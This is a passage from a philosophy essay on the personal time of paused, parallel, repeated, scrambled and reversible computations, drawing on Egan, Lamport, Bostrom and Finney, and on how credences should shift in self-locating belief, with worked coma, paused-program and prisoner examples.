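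Captain America seems to exist throughout, because his body does. One could identify him with his conscious life instead, but then he would also stop existing whenever he slept without dreaming, which few people would accept. The program's case is less clear, because the file exists all year but the running computation does not. Maslen mentions two comparable objects: Derek Parfit's gold watch, which lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month, and Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*, which might stop existing if someone destroyed every cast, and exist again when someone made a new cast from a surviving mold. A saved file is rather like the mold, since an operator can use it to restart the computation on new hardware.

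Pairing subjects with external times adds centers for the year of the pause only if the subject is something that lasts through it, such as the file or a body. If the subject is the running computation, it doesn't exist during the pause, so the pairing adds no centers for that year.

A gap in existence may matter less to the subject than existing in a deprived condition. Pruss (2026), in *Corruptionism and time travel*, discusses the Christian view that people cease to exist at death and return at the resurrection. Pruss objects that this view makes death much like a jump into the future, which isn't bad in itself, whereas death is. The objection assumes that a gap in existence does no harm in itself. Pruss thinks that existing in a deprived condition is harmful, and gives the example of a faulty time machine that sends a man's arms into the future, so that he lives without them until he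 reaches that time.

It is hard to believe that a gap would have been better for Captain America than 70 years of being unable to think or move, as this line of thought might suggest. Either way, he would miss the same decades with his friends and wake up to the same world, and he could not tell from memory which had happened.

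## Can a computation's own steps serve as its time?

If we measure a program's personal time by its step count, a year that it spends as a saved file adds nothing.

The step count also doesn't depend on the computer's speed. If a computer carries out r steps per second, the external time of step p is c(p) = s + p/r, where s is the start time. Halving r doubles the time measured by the office clock between any two steps, but doesn't change the steps' numbers.

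Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines how this would seem to a person. Paul Durham has his brain scanned and runs a simulation of himself, called a Copy, that thinks seventeen times more slowly than a brain. The Copy listens to Philip Glass, and the music grips him as it always has, although each note lasts seventeen times as long as normal by outside clocks. He decides that he would feel the same if people had done the calculations on abacuses over thousands of years. Another Copy is ninety years old by one measure and eighty-five and a half by another.

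A novel isn't evidence of how a simulated person would feel, but there is a good argument for part of what Durham's Copy concludes. Suppose a program is deterministic, so that its present state and inputs settle what it does next. If it receives the same inputs at the same steps, it goes through the same states at any speed, including every state in which it estimates how long something took. So no one can tell from the program's outputs or memories how fast the machine was running.

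### What counts as a step?

We could measure a computation's time by counting the ticks of the processor's internal clock, which engineers call cycles. We could instead count the operations that the program specifies, such as adding two numbers, or the changes in what the subject thinks. The choice can change which part of a run counts as longer.

Suppose a program has two thoughts. The first takes 100 operations and the second takes 900. Each operation uses one cycle, but the processor also waits 50 cycles whenever it fetches data from memory. It does this 36 times during the first thought and 4 times during the second.

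| What we count | First thought | Second thought |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | 1 | 1 |
| Program operations | 100 | 900 |
| Processor cycles | 1,900 | 1,100 |

The two thoughts are equally long by the first count, the second is nine times as long by the next, and the first is longer by the last. With faster memory chips, the program would spend less time waiting, so the first thought would take fewer cycles even though the program did exactly what it did before. This is a bad result for a measure whose main attraction is that it ignores hardware speed.

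Program operations depend on how the programmer has the computer calculate one thought from the last, though not on the memory chips. In Egan's novel, Durham asks his Copy to count to ten at one-second intervals, and changes how often the computer produces a complete description of the Copy's brain. In the first trial it produces one for every millisecond of simulated time, or 10,000 in total. In the last it produces only one, at the end of the ten seconds, after a vast number of intermediate calculations. The Copy notices no difference, and a second Copy, run normally for comparison, ends up in the same state. If each complete description were a step, the first run would have lasted 10,000 times as long as the last, even though the Copy counted to ten in both.

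Durham also saves money while the Copy sleeps, by shutting down part of the simulation and taking shortcuts with most of the rest. The Copy gets six hours' sleep in ten hours of real time, instead of the usual 6 × 17 = 102 hours. He wakes up in the same condition as if the full simulation had kept running. If we measured his night by the computer's work, and the computer worked at its usual rate, he would have slept for about 35 minutes.

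Counting changes in thought avoids these problems, but we then need a rule for where one thought ends and the next begins. Engineers can choose whatever unit suits them. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport allows a single event to be anything from one machine instruction to a whole subprogram, depending on the application. A theory of personal time can't leave that choice open if it has to determine which of two thoughts took longer.

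All three counts agree that the first thought came first. So if a program does one thing at a time, its steps give its thoughts a definite order, but how far apart the thoughts are depends on the unit we choose. Maslen found much the same about causal accounts of personal time, which order the stages of a life without determining the distances between them.

### Steps and felt duration

Felt duration, or how long time feels to the subject, differs from any simple count of steps, though it might seem to be the right unit. Andreas Mogensen shows why they differ in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), which surveys what felt duration could be. He is mainly interested in whether a pain is worse for someone if it feels longer.

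Mogensen separates felt duration from judged duration, which is how long the subject believes something took. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes may believe that it was only five, but this mistake doesn't make her any better off. Judgments can also be wrong by much more. One of Egan's Copies has been climbing down an endless skyscraper for seven minutes, but he seems to remember having done so forever because he planted false memories in advance.

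Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips have both defended the theory that how long an event seems to last depends on how fast we think compared with the speed of the events we perceive. The theory fits reports from people in sudden danger. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On this theory, his thoughts sped up, so the car seemed slow by comparison.

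This comparison needs both the speed of thinking and the speed of outside events, and a step count supplies only the first. When Durham's Copy watches live television, a whole comedy episode seems to last less than two minutes and the soundtrack is a squeal. If someone slowed the broadcast by a factor of seventeen, the world would stop seeming fast, even though the Copy's thinking would take as many steps per second as before. The theory also needs a way to measure the amount of thinking, and Mogensen doubts that there are natural units for it, especially when we compare very different minds. He likens this to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

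Carla Merino-Rajme's theory is closer to step counting. She proposes that experience comes in discrete frames, each of which feels like one unit of time, so an event that takes up more frames feels longer. Mogensen cites experiments by Michael Herzog and colleagues as support for such frames. Two small sideways shifts in a stream of lines can cancel out if they go in opposite directions and fall within 450 milliseconds of each other, and the viewer then sees neither. With shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancel, even though the second and third are closer together. The brain seems to collect information for about 450 milliseconds, settle what the viewer sees, and start again.

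If human experience works like this, we could count a person's frames. But the frames wouldn't correspond to the operations of a computer simulating that person, since the computer could perform billions of operations per frame. Minds also don't seem to need frames. A mind whose experience flowed continuously would have no frames, uncountably many, or just one for each waking period. If it had one for each waking period, measuring time in frames would make eight hours of pain no longer than one second of it.

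Many people still find it obvious that two runs of one program must contain the same amount of subjective time. In Mogensen's example, tiny probes record the neural activity of a woman, Simone, throughout her life. After her death, people simulate that life at different speeds, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. The computations are the same, and a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, doesn't specify how long each state lasts. Mogensen replies that this is a well-known limitation of the model. Experience takes time, so a model that leaves time out is probably incomplete.

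To argue instead that Simone couldn't tell the runs apart, we have to compare them moment by moment, which means deciding which moments correspond. If we match them by the clock, she is a child in one run when she is already dead in the other. If we match them by step, the runs are indistinguishable, but then we have already assumed that steps are the right measure. Allowing any one-to-one matching doesn't help. Take two minds without lasting memories, one that feels a constant pain for one second and one that feels it for two. Matching each time t in the first with 2t in the second makes them indistinguishable throughout, yet Mogensen thinks the second pain is plainly twice as long.

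His example damages step counts less than matchings in general, because a computer simulating the longer pain at the same speed would take twice as many steps. But it shows that a one-to-one matching of states can preserve their order without preserving the time between them. Simone's runs have the same steps in the same order, but we need a further argument to show that equal numbers of steps are equal amounts of time.

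### Steps without an order

Parallel processing makes even the order of steps uncertain. Many computers run several processors at once, and the parts of a brain also work side by side. Lamport studied groups of processes that communicate by sending messages, and defined what it is for one event to happen before another without mentioning clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if

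- a and b belong to the same process and a comes first;
- a is the sending of a message and b is its arrival; or
- there is an event x such that a → x and x → b.

The notation a → b means that event a happened before event b, and so could have influenced it. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, in which case neither could have influenced the other.

Suppose processor P carries out p₁, p₂ and p₃, processor Q carries out q₁, q₂ and q₃, and P sends Q a message at p₂ that arrives at q₃. Then p₁ happened before q₃, because p₁ → p₂ and p₂ → q₃. But p₁ and q₁ are concurrent, and p₃ is concurrent with everything that Q does. There are 20 ways to merge the two sequences into a single line without reordering either of them. Four put q₃ before p₂, so the message would arrive before P sends it. The other 16 are consistent with what happened.

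Lamport's logical clocks produce one of these lines. A logical clock gives each event a number C, and the only requirement is that C(a) < C(b) whenever a → b. To meet it, each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message it sends. The receiver then moves its own counter past that number if necessary. In the example, both processors can number their events 1, 2 and 3, and Lamport breaks the ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. If P ranks first, the order is p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂, p₃, q₃. If Q ranks first, it is q₁, p₁, q₂, p₂, q₃, p₃. If Q instead numbers its events 10, 20 and 30, all of P's events come before all of Q's. All three orders are correct, and nothing in the computation favors one over the others.

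The amount of time is uncertain too. Six events occurred, but the longest chain in which each event happened before the next has only three. Spreading the same work over more processors can shorten the longest chain without changing the total number of events, so we would have to decide which number is the subject's personal time.

In his note on the paper, Lamport credits the idea to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other. But the order in relativity depends on every signal that could have passed between two events, whereas Lamport's depends only on the messages that processes actually send. Two processors on one desk may run for an hour without exchanging a message, and then nothing one does during that hour happened before, in Lamport's sense, anything the other does. The office clock still orders nearly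 all of these events, so external time provides an order that the computation's own structure lacks.

Whether this matters for self-locating belief depends on how the subject forms its beliefs. Suppose P recognizes a face, Q recognizes a voice, and the program combines the results into the belief that its friend is speaking. The belief comes after both results on every correct numbering of the steps, and the order of the two results makes no difference. But if P and Q each form a complete belief before either affects the other, the steps may not settle which belief the program formed first.

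A step count can also miss a real order between events. Lamport imagines a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first, because the phone call wasn't one of its messages. Something similar could happen in a robot if one processor made it speak and another received the sound through a microphone. If we count only the messages inside the robot, a correct numbering could put receiving the sound before speaking. To rule this out, we have to include events outside the robot that connect its parts.

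The level of description affects the order of a computation's steps as well as their metric. A lecture in the University of Otago's *COSC441 Concurrent Programming* points out that C doesn't fully fix the order of operations even in a single-threaded program. If a program calls a function f on the results of g and h, both must finish before f starts, but either can run first. The elementary events on the machine still happen in a definite order, so one run can be completely ordered as a series of machine events but only partially ordered as a series of program steps.

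### The same step on Monday and Tuesday

Repetition is a problem even for a program whose steps form a single sequence. Suppose an operator saves a program at step 400. On Monday she loads the file, runs the program to step 600, and deletes the result. On Tuesday she loads the same file and runs the program again with the same inputs. The program is at step 500 once on Monday and once on Tuesday.

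This reverses the case of the time traveler who talks to her younger self, where two personal times fall on one date. Here step 500 happens on both Monday and Tuesday, so c(500) has no single value and c is no longer a function of p. If the program thinks "It is Monday" at step 500, it is right the first time and wrong the second, but the center (w, the program, 500) is the same both times.

Adding the date to the center separates the two situations, unless the operator loads the file on two machines at once. In that case, we could label each run and write the center as (w, the program, run 2, 500), or treat each run as a separate subject. The labels don't have to reflect the order of the runs.

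The program's history splits at step 400 into two branches, because Tuesday's run depends on the saved file and not on anything that happened after step 400 on Monday. Lewis's causal requirement, which keeps Sam's years from being part of Fred's life, also keeps Monday's last 200 steps from being part of Tuesday's past. Tuesday's count therefore shouldn't include those steps, as it would if it continued from where Monday's run stopped and the second occurrence of step 500 became step 700.

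The second run might add nothing for the subject. In Egan's novel, a surgeon named John Vines runs the first conscious Copy, which begs him to shut it down. He does, but later repeats the demonstration several times, reasoning that running exactly the same simulation again can't cause any more distress.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against this kind of reasoning in 2006. He calls the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences Duplication, and the view that they share one Unification. The dispute is about how many experiences there are, not whether there are two people, and Bostrom thinks the answer has practical consequences. Unification seems to imply that there is nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain, since no further pain would result, and he finds this hard to believe.

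The problem is worse in an infinite universe, where Bostrom thinks random processes would produce every possible brain state. Every possible pain would then already exist, and Unification would imply that nobody could cause another one.

He also argues that Unification would undermine the evidence we get from observation. Space contains faint background radiation at a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. Our reading of 2.7 is evidence for the true temperature because far more observers get that reading than get 3.1. But on Unification there is just one experience of each exact kind, however many brains have it, so the misleading experiences would be about as numerous as the accurate ones.

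Another of his objections concerns identical states at different times, so it applies directly to Monday and Tuesday. If Unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never existed anywhere, and stop two minutes later, when it entered states that some other brain had been in long ago. It would be strange for your experience to depend on the remote past in this way.

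Arnold Zuboff defends Unification as part of his argument that there is only one person in all conscious life. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching parts until all the matter has changed places. If you began as one of the brains, you are now at the other end of the table, but you did not move there at any point. Zuboff infers that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that two experiences could continue throughout, one at each end, whatever we say about which brain or person is which. His reply seems right, because the puzzle is about where you are, and it arises only when we ask which of the two experiences is yours.

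A theory of centers needs two situations even if Unification is true. If the program prints "It is Monday" on both days, one printout is true and the other is false. If a single experience underlies both printouts, the sentence is true at one of the places where that experience occurs and false at the other, so the experience alone can't be the center.

Bostrom also shows that the number of runs may be hard to determine. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. We slide a thin layer of insulation down the middle of each wire, do the same for every other component, and then move the halves apart. We start with one computer and end with two. The insulation must have created the second experience, since the halves were already working separately before we moved them. Without the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through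 the lower half, whereas with it, the two halves would respond independently if given different inputs. So whether there are two runs depends partly on what the components would do in circumstances that never arise.

If the insulation is patchy or unreliable, the halves are only partly independent, and Bostrom is willing to speak of a fractional number of minds. An unreliable computer that happens to make no mistakes might produce 0.85 of a mind. He admits this is puzzling, and considers saying instead that the number of minds is indeterminate. Labels like "run 2" assume a whole number of runs, so they would need revising in either case.

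### Scrambled steps

In the experiments behind the central idea of Egan's novel, Durham keeps the simulation at one description per millisecond but changes the order in which the computer produces them. The computer works through the states in reverse, then with the odd-numbered states before the even ones, then in ten, twenty and a hundred interleaved sets, and finally with all 10,000 states in a pseudo-random order. Each time, the Copy counts from one to ten as usual. The Copy concludes that if the computer produces his states in the order DBCEA and it still feels like ABCDE, cause and effect can't matter to his experience.

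For these five states, external time runs from 1 to 5 in the order D, B, C, E, A. If we give A to E the personal times 1 to 5, then

c(1) = 5, c(2) = 2, c(3) = 3, c(4) = 1, c(5) = 4.

This assignment satisfies a definition based only on regularities. The states show a man whose memories accumulate and who says "two" after "one" when they are arranged as ABCDE, but they make no sense when arranged by date. By this definition he is a time traveler who jumps three times in five steps, since only the move from B to C follows the order of dates without a break. Counting the computer's steps gives a different order, because the computer produced D first.

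A requirement that each stage depend causally on the one just before it in personal time seems to rule out ABCDE. D would have to depend on C, but the computer produced D before C, so it cannot do so unless causes can come after their effects.

However, the computer had to get D from somewhere. In *The Dust Theory*, a list of answers to readers' questions, Egan concedes that it would almost certainly be impossible to work out the Copy's state after ten seconds without first working out thousands of states in between. He suggests that the computer could calculate those states in some unusual code, and only then write the standard versions in the scrambled order. He also says it is arguably obvious that the choice of code makes no difference to the Copy.

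If the code makes no difference, this repair weakens the Copy's conclusion. The coded states would be just as much the Copy's states as the standard ones, and the computer would produce them in the order ABCDE, each from the one before. The Copy would therefore have counted to ten in the ordinary way before the scrambling began. The scrambled run would be a shuffled transcript, and the Copy's failure to remember anything odd would not be evidence either way about whether the transcript was conscious. Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state is determined in advance.

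Scrambling has another limit in the novel. When the Copy asks Durham to count aloud to him during a scrambled run, Durham answers that the computer can't work out a later state before it knows what the Copy has perceived, so he has to record himself first and play the recording. A subject in live contact with its surroundings therefore can't have its states scrambled, and the order in which it experiences them has to match their order in external time.

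Some readers have objected to Egan that a series of states is conscious only if the states really cause one another. He replies that causation is nothing more than correlations between states. If that is right, the causal requirement is nearly equivalent to the regularity-based definition, and it can't exclude the scrambled order. Hal Finney, a computer scientist who discussed these questions on several mailing lists, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2002 message on causality. He argued that if a system with the right causal structure has a mind and a passive copy of the same pattern doesn't, then causation must be a real feature of the world and not a by-product of how we perceive the world.

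Without some restriction, the regularity-based definition has a serious problem. The Copy wonders whether a large enough collection of random numbers would contain conscious lives that assemble themselves from moments scattered through time. The novel calls these moments dust. Egan doesn't take the idea very seriously. He argues that if every such arrangement contained observers, those surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those who, like us, see simple and uniform laws.

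One could limit the definition without appealing to causation. In *Maudlin's Machine and the UDist* (2005), Finney considers the worry that a clock carries out every possible computation, since we can pair each of its ticks with any state we like. He replies that the list of pairings must be about as long as the computation, so the clock contributes nothing. The test is how short a program could turn the physical events into the computation. The scrambled Copy does well because listing the order of its 10,000 shuffled states takes about 15 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a description of a brain. A pseudo-random order takes even less because a short formula generates it. The test therefore excludes the clock and the dust but not ABCDE.

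Finney's test also counts a replayed recording about as much as the original computation. He contrasts running a calculation again with passively replaying a record of what each component did. The replay goes through the same states in the same order, but it wouldn't respond correctly to a different input, so many philosophers would say that it isn't carrying out the computation. A step count based on operations would also exclude the replay, since a machine that only plays back a record performs none of the program's additions or comparisons.

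### Running backward

The reverse run in the novel still doesn't compute any state from the one after it, but some machines could. An ordinary computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 can't recover what it added, which might have been 1 and 4. If it also keeps the 2, it can subtract to recover the 3. Bennett (1982) describes computers in which every step can be reversed, so that no state has more than one possible predecessor. In one design, the Brownian computer, random thermal motion pushes the machine back and forth along its path of states.

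In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, Lee Corbin (2001) asked a mailing list whether a conscious machine of this kind would still be conscious when it ran backward. He was inclined to think it would. Jim Fehlinger's reply quotes him as arguing that undoing a calculation is exactly what would happen if the direction of time were reversed, and that nothing in nature marks one direction as the real one. Corbin concluded that "un-experiencing" something should be just as much fun as experiencing it.

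Finney pointed out that such a computer would move through its steps in a random walk, and Robin Hanson added that it needs a small forward bias to make predictable progress. Suppose 51 percent of its steps go forward and 49 percent go back. It then advances 0.02 steps on average for each step it takes, so advancing 1,000 steps requires about 50,000 steps, of which 24,500 undo earlier ones. We could call either 1,000 or 50,000 the program's step count.

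To see what depends on the choice, suppose the machine goes from A to B to C, back to B, and then through C to D.

| State | A | B | C | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Net progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A definition based on regularities favors counting net progress, because memories accumulate from A to D and the repeated states fit that pattern only if they have the same numbers as the originals. The causal order favors counting steps taken. The machine reached B the second time by undoing C, so the second B depends on the first C and comes after it, despite having one memory fewer. The same conflict between causal order and the usual direction of a life arises for Bernstein's traveler, who grows younger inside his machine.

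The program can track only its net progress, because any counter in its memory runs backward when the machine does, and reads 3 when the machine reaches D. As Finney noted, if we ask a person about a step after the machine has undone it, the answer will be the same as if the step had never happened. So we can't use the person's answers to learn what it is like to lose a memory in this way, or whether it is like anything. In another message, Finney suggested that his readers might already have un-read and re-read that message half a dozen times.

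That is a reason to use net progress to describe what the program can know about its own past, but net progress doesn't identify the program's situation. The program has the same internal state and the same net progress on both visits to B, as it does at step 500 on Monday and on Tuesday. Only external time or the number of steps taken distinguishes the two visits.

Computers can also discard steps without reversing them one by one. *What we remember of our conscious experience* (Corbin, 2001) quotes an example Finney proposed in 1997, in which one processor simulates part of a brain and predicts the signals that will arrive from the rest. If the prediction is wrong, the processor returns to its earlier state and restarts with the correct signals. Suppose it makes a wrong prediction at step 400, runs on to step 700, and then goes back. The simulated person will never remember those 300 steps,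 and nothing later in his thinking depends on them. They aren't part of the past of the person who continues from step 400 with the correct signals. If there was any experience on this abandoned branch, a belief at its step 500 needs a different center from a belief at step 500 of the branch that continued.

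## How should beliefs be updated when the two times come apart?

The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. When someone learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E:

Cr_new(A) = Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E).

Conditionalization works for facts that stay the same, such as the atomic number of lead, but it fails for "it is Sunday". A woman who is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday has zero credence in "it is Monday". Conditionalization can never raise a credence from zero, so she would stay certain forever that it is Sunday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule for uncertain evidence has the same problem.

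Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, observes that someone could shut her eyes and ears on Thursday and still rationally believe a day later that it is Friday. She hasn't learned anything about the world that she could conditionalize on, but her position in it has changed, so her beliefs must change too.

### Pulling and pushing

One remedy is to move the old credences forward before conditionalizing on the new evidence. In a blog post, *Belief update*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes two ways of doing this.

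On a "pulling" account, the subject works out at the later time how much external time has passed. If the interval is i, the shifted credence of a center with world w, subject j and time t is

Cr_shift(w, j, t) = Cr(w, j, t − i).

With i = 24 hours, the new credence in Monday is the old credence in Sunday. If the subject is unsure how much time has passed and gives each interval i a probability P(i), we add up the possibilities:

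Cr_shift(w, j, t) = Σ P(i) × Cr(w, j, t − i).

She then conditionalizes on her new evidence as usual.

Spohn defends a rule of this kind for changes due only to our inner sense of time. In his example, someone was unsure whether it was June 6 or 7, and is now also unsure whether one or two days have passed. Suppose she gave the two dates equal credence and is 60 percent confident that only one day has passed. It is now June 8 if it was June 6 and two days have passed, or if it was June 7 and one day has passed, so her credence in June 8 is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Her credence in June 7 is 0.3, and in June 9 it is 0.2.

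A "pushing" account has no separate step for estimating an interval. It uses each center's epistemic successor, which is the next point in that subject's own history of belief, however much external time lies between. If every center x has one successor s(x), and no two centers share one, the rule is

Cr_shift(s(x)) = Cr(x), and then Cr_new(A) = Cr_shift(A | E).

The new credence in A is the old credence that A would be true at the next point, given that E would be true there.

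In *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), Schwarz takes the next point to be the next one at which information arrives. An update rule can't skip such points, because if a man learns something on Tuesday, a rule that goes straight from his Monday credences to his Wednesday evidence will leave out what he learned.

Schwarz (2015) says in *Belief update across fission* that engineers and computer scientists have long used this combination of shifting and conditionalizing, and that he and Christopher Meacham rediscovered it for philosophy. He also gives a betting argument for it. Suppose a bookmaker could guarantee that someone who follows the rule loses overall, by selling her some bets now and others after she gets her evidence. Each later bet on A, offered if she learns E, has the same payoffs as a bet she could make now on A's being true at the next point, conditional on E's being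 true there. Because she follows the rule, she finds the two bets equally attractive. So the bookmaker could sell her the whole losing package now, which is impossible if her present credences obey the laws of probability.

### Waking from a coma

Schwarz's main objection to pulling is a medical case. Doctors are about to put a patient into a coma. She is 90 percent confident that they will wake her after a week and 10 percent confident that they will wake her after a day. Her inner sense of time doesn't work in a coma, and she knows this. However long she is unconscious, she will wake up feeling that about a day has passed. The feeling gives 90 percent to one day, 5 percent to two days and 1 percent to a week. (The rest goes to other lengths, which she has already ruled out.)

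On a pulling account, this feeling determines how far to shift her old credences. In the worlds where the coma lasts a week, 90 percent of her credence moves to a time one day later, when she is still unconscious. She loses that credence when she conditionalizes on just waking up, and keeps only the 1 percent that moved a full week ahead.

| Length of coma | Credence before | Credence moved to the moment of waking, by pulling | Final credence, by pulling | Final credence, by pushing |
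|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 90% | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| One day | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Pulling therefore makes her 91 percent confident that she was unconscious for only a day. This is clearly wrong, because she knew all along that she would have this feeling either way. On a pushing account, the successor of her last moment before the coma is the moment of waking, which is a week later in some worlds and a day later in others. Her credence in each world stays the same, so she remains 90 percent confident that she was unconscious for a week.

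Under pushing, her inner sense of time counts as evidence, like any other sense. Suppose she would have the feeling 90 percent of the time after a day's coma and only 30 percent of the time after a week's. The feeling would be evidence for the shorter coma, and her credence in a week would fall from 90 percent to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.09) = 75 percent.

A defender of pulling could give the intervals different probabilities in different worlds, so that credence moves seven days in the week-long worlds and one day in the others. This gives the right answer, but only by taking the intervals from what the subject believed before the coma, which is what pushing does. Spohn's rule treats uncertainty about the earlier date and the interval as independent, and he says he has no idea how they could depend on each other. He restricts the rule to periods in which only the sense of time changes a person's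 beliefs, so it isn't a full account of the coma. But the case shows how an interval can depend on which world the subject is in, and she may already have good information about that.

Schwarz suspects that pulling is tempting because we imagine our earlier self as an expert somewhere else. If a friend farther along a path phones to say "there are strawberries here", we need to know how far ahead she is before we can use the information. But a person's present beliefs developed from her last belief state, so she doesn't have to locate that state first, as she would with a report from an unknown location.

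### A program that expects a pause

A program that an operator might pause is a more extreme case, because the program may have no sense at all of the missing time. Suppose it is noon on Sunday, the program has just carried out step 1,000,000, and the operator might now pause it. The program assigns a probability of 10 percent to no pause, 60 percent to a one-day pause, and 30 percent to a two-day pause.

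| World | Credence | Date of step 1,000,000 | Date of step 1,000,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | Sunday | Sunday |
| One-day pause | 60% | Sunday | Monday |
| Two-day pause | 30% | Sunday | Tuesday |

Pushing moves each world's credence to step 1,000,001. The program is then 60 percent confident that it is Monday, although this step seems to the program to follow the last one as directly as any other. If it learns there was a pause, its credence in Monday rises to 60/90, or two thirds.

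Now suppose the program uses a pulling rule and estimates from its own processing that a microsecond has passed. All its credence moves to a microsecond after noon on Sunday. In the worlds with a pause, the program isn't running then, so when it conditionalizes on the fact that it is running, it becomes certain that nobody paused it. If it had been certain beforehand that there would be a pause, conditionalizing would rule out every possibility.

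We can write the program's centers using only its step count. Let c_w(p) be the external time of step p in world w. The shift is then

Cr_shift(w, p + 1) = Cr(w, p),

and "it is Monday" is the set of centers (w, p) for which c_w(p) falls on a Monday. The center doesn't include a date, but its date is still a fact about it, just as the weather is. (This is the relabeling described earlier.) The program knows exactly which step it is on and is unsure of the date because it doesn't know which world it is in.

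In this notation, pushing looks like pulling by one step. So pulling goes wrong in the coma case because it measures the shift in external time, not because it shifts every world by the same amount. Personal time, the order of the subject's own history, determines where the subject's credence goes next, but many of the beliefs that change as a result are about external time, such as what the date is.

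The shift requires only an order for personal time, since a successor is whatever comes next. Maslen's causal definition, which gives an order but no metric, would be enough. We can count either processor cycles or thoughts, as long as we include every point at which evidence arrives.

If a program knows that its operator sometimes pauses it, it should also become gradually less certain of the date. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a day-long pause after each step. After a million steps, its credence that there has been no pause should be (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, even if it has noticed nothing unusual.

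### Rip Van Winkle and the prisoner

David Kaplan discusses a human version of this problem in *Demonstratives* (1989). Someone who thinks "today is a nice day" can keep that belief overnight by switching to "yesterday was a nice day". But if Rip Van Winkle makes the same switch after sleeping for twenty years without realizing it, he is thinking about the wrong day. If keeping a belief requires switching correctly, Rip has lost his belief just by losing track of time, which Kaplan finds strange.

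The word "yesterday" causes the trouble because it refers to a day at a fixed external interval from the present. On waking, Rip can safely think "it was a nice day when I fell asleep", which is true whether he slept for eight hours or twenty years because it identifies the day by its place in his own life. Perry's Rip, who wakes up still thinking he is a young man, makes a more basic mistake, because he hasn't shifted his beliefs at all.

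Schwarz points out in his paper on fission that the update depends on the changes that the subject thinks possible, not the change that actually occurs. So if Rip expected an ordinary night's sleep, he should wake up believing, wrongly, that it is the next morning. He then finds that his beard has grown a foot long. If he had given a twenty-year sleep one chance in a million, and the beard is a billion times more likely after such a sleep than after a normal one, the odds become about a thousand to one in favor of twenty years. But if he had given such a sleep no credence, no evidence could make him believe it, so pushing works only for subjects who already give some credence to strange gaps in their lives.

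Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) describes a prisoner for whom personal time and external time agree. He has no clock, and he knows that a fair coin will determine whether the light in his cell goes out at midnight or stays on all night. At six in the evening he knows the time and gives each outcome a credence of one half. At half past eleven the light is on, as it would be either way. But by then he can't be sure that midnight hasn't passed, and if it has, the light being on means that it will stay on.

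Suppose that, going by his sense of time alone, he would give 20 percent to its being after midnight. If the light is due to go out, there is then an 80 percent chance that it would still be on. His credence that it is due to go out should therefore be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 4/9, or about 44 percent.

He could have predicted at six that his credence would be below one half at 11:30. This seems to violate the reflection principle. According to *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the principle is roughly that you should believe something now if you expect to believe it later, provided nothing impairs your reasoning in the meantime.

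The violation depends on which time we use to pick out the later moment. Suppose that at six the prisoner thinks ahead to the moment when it will feel like half past eleven. By his own estimate, there is a 20 percent chance that midnight will have passed by then, so there is a 10 percent chance that the light will already have gone out. In that case he will be certain of the outcome. Otherwise his credence will be 4/9. The average is

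0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5,

which is exactly his credence at six. He can predict a fall only by choosing the later moment with a clock he won't be able to see. If he follows his own sequence of experiences, nothing has gone wrong, and his credence changes because he keeps getting evidence from the light.

Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, uses the prisoner in a broader dispute over whether the mere passing of time calls for new rules for updating beliefs. Bradley argues that it does not, and that in an important range of cases, acquiring a belief about the time should not affect beliefs about unchanging facts.

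### When the next point is earlier, or there are two

The next point in a subject's personal time can have an earlier external date. Suppose a traveler in 2100 is 70 percent confident that her machine will take her to 2000 and 30 percent confident that it will take her to 1900. On a pushing account, those are also her credences about the current year when she steps out, before she looks around. She still believes that a certain war begins in 2050, but she goes from believing "the war has begun" to believing "the war will begin". Spohn's rule doesn't allow for this, because he assumes that the subject never takes the state that is later in personal time to have an earlier date. He could easily add negative intervals, but they would be open to the same objection as the positive ones.

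When two stages of one person exist at the same external time, specifying the person and the time is also not enough to determine a stage's successor. In the supermarket, old Perry's successor is the old man a moment later, who remembers what old Perry was just thinking, not the young man with the torn sack. Schwarz avoids the problem by starting with maximally specific possibilities, each of which includes a position on a personal trajectory.

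Forks are harder, because one state has several successors. Schwarz imagines a man who goes to sleep on a planet called Sunday. A machine scans and destroys his body and builds a new one on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it builds another on a moon called Tuesday. If each successor inherited the full credence of the state it came from, Heads-Monday, Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday would get one half each, which adds up to one and a half. Schwarz therefore divides a center's credence among its successors:

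Cr_shift(y) = Σ Cr(x) × τ(x, y),

where τ(x, y) is the fraction of x's credence that goes to y. With an even split, the three possibilities get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

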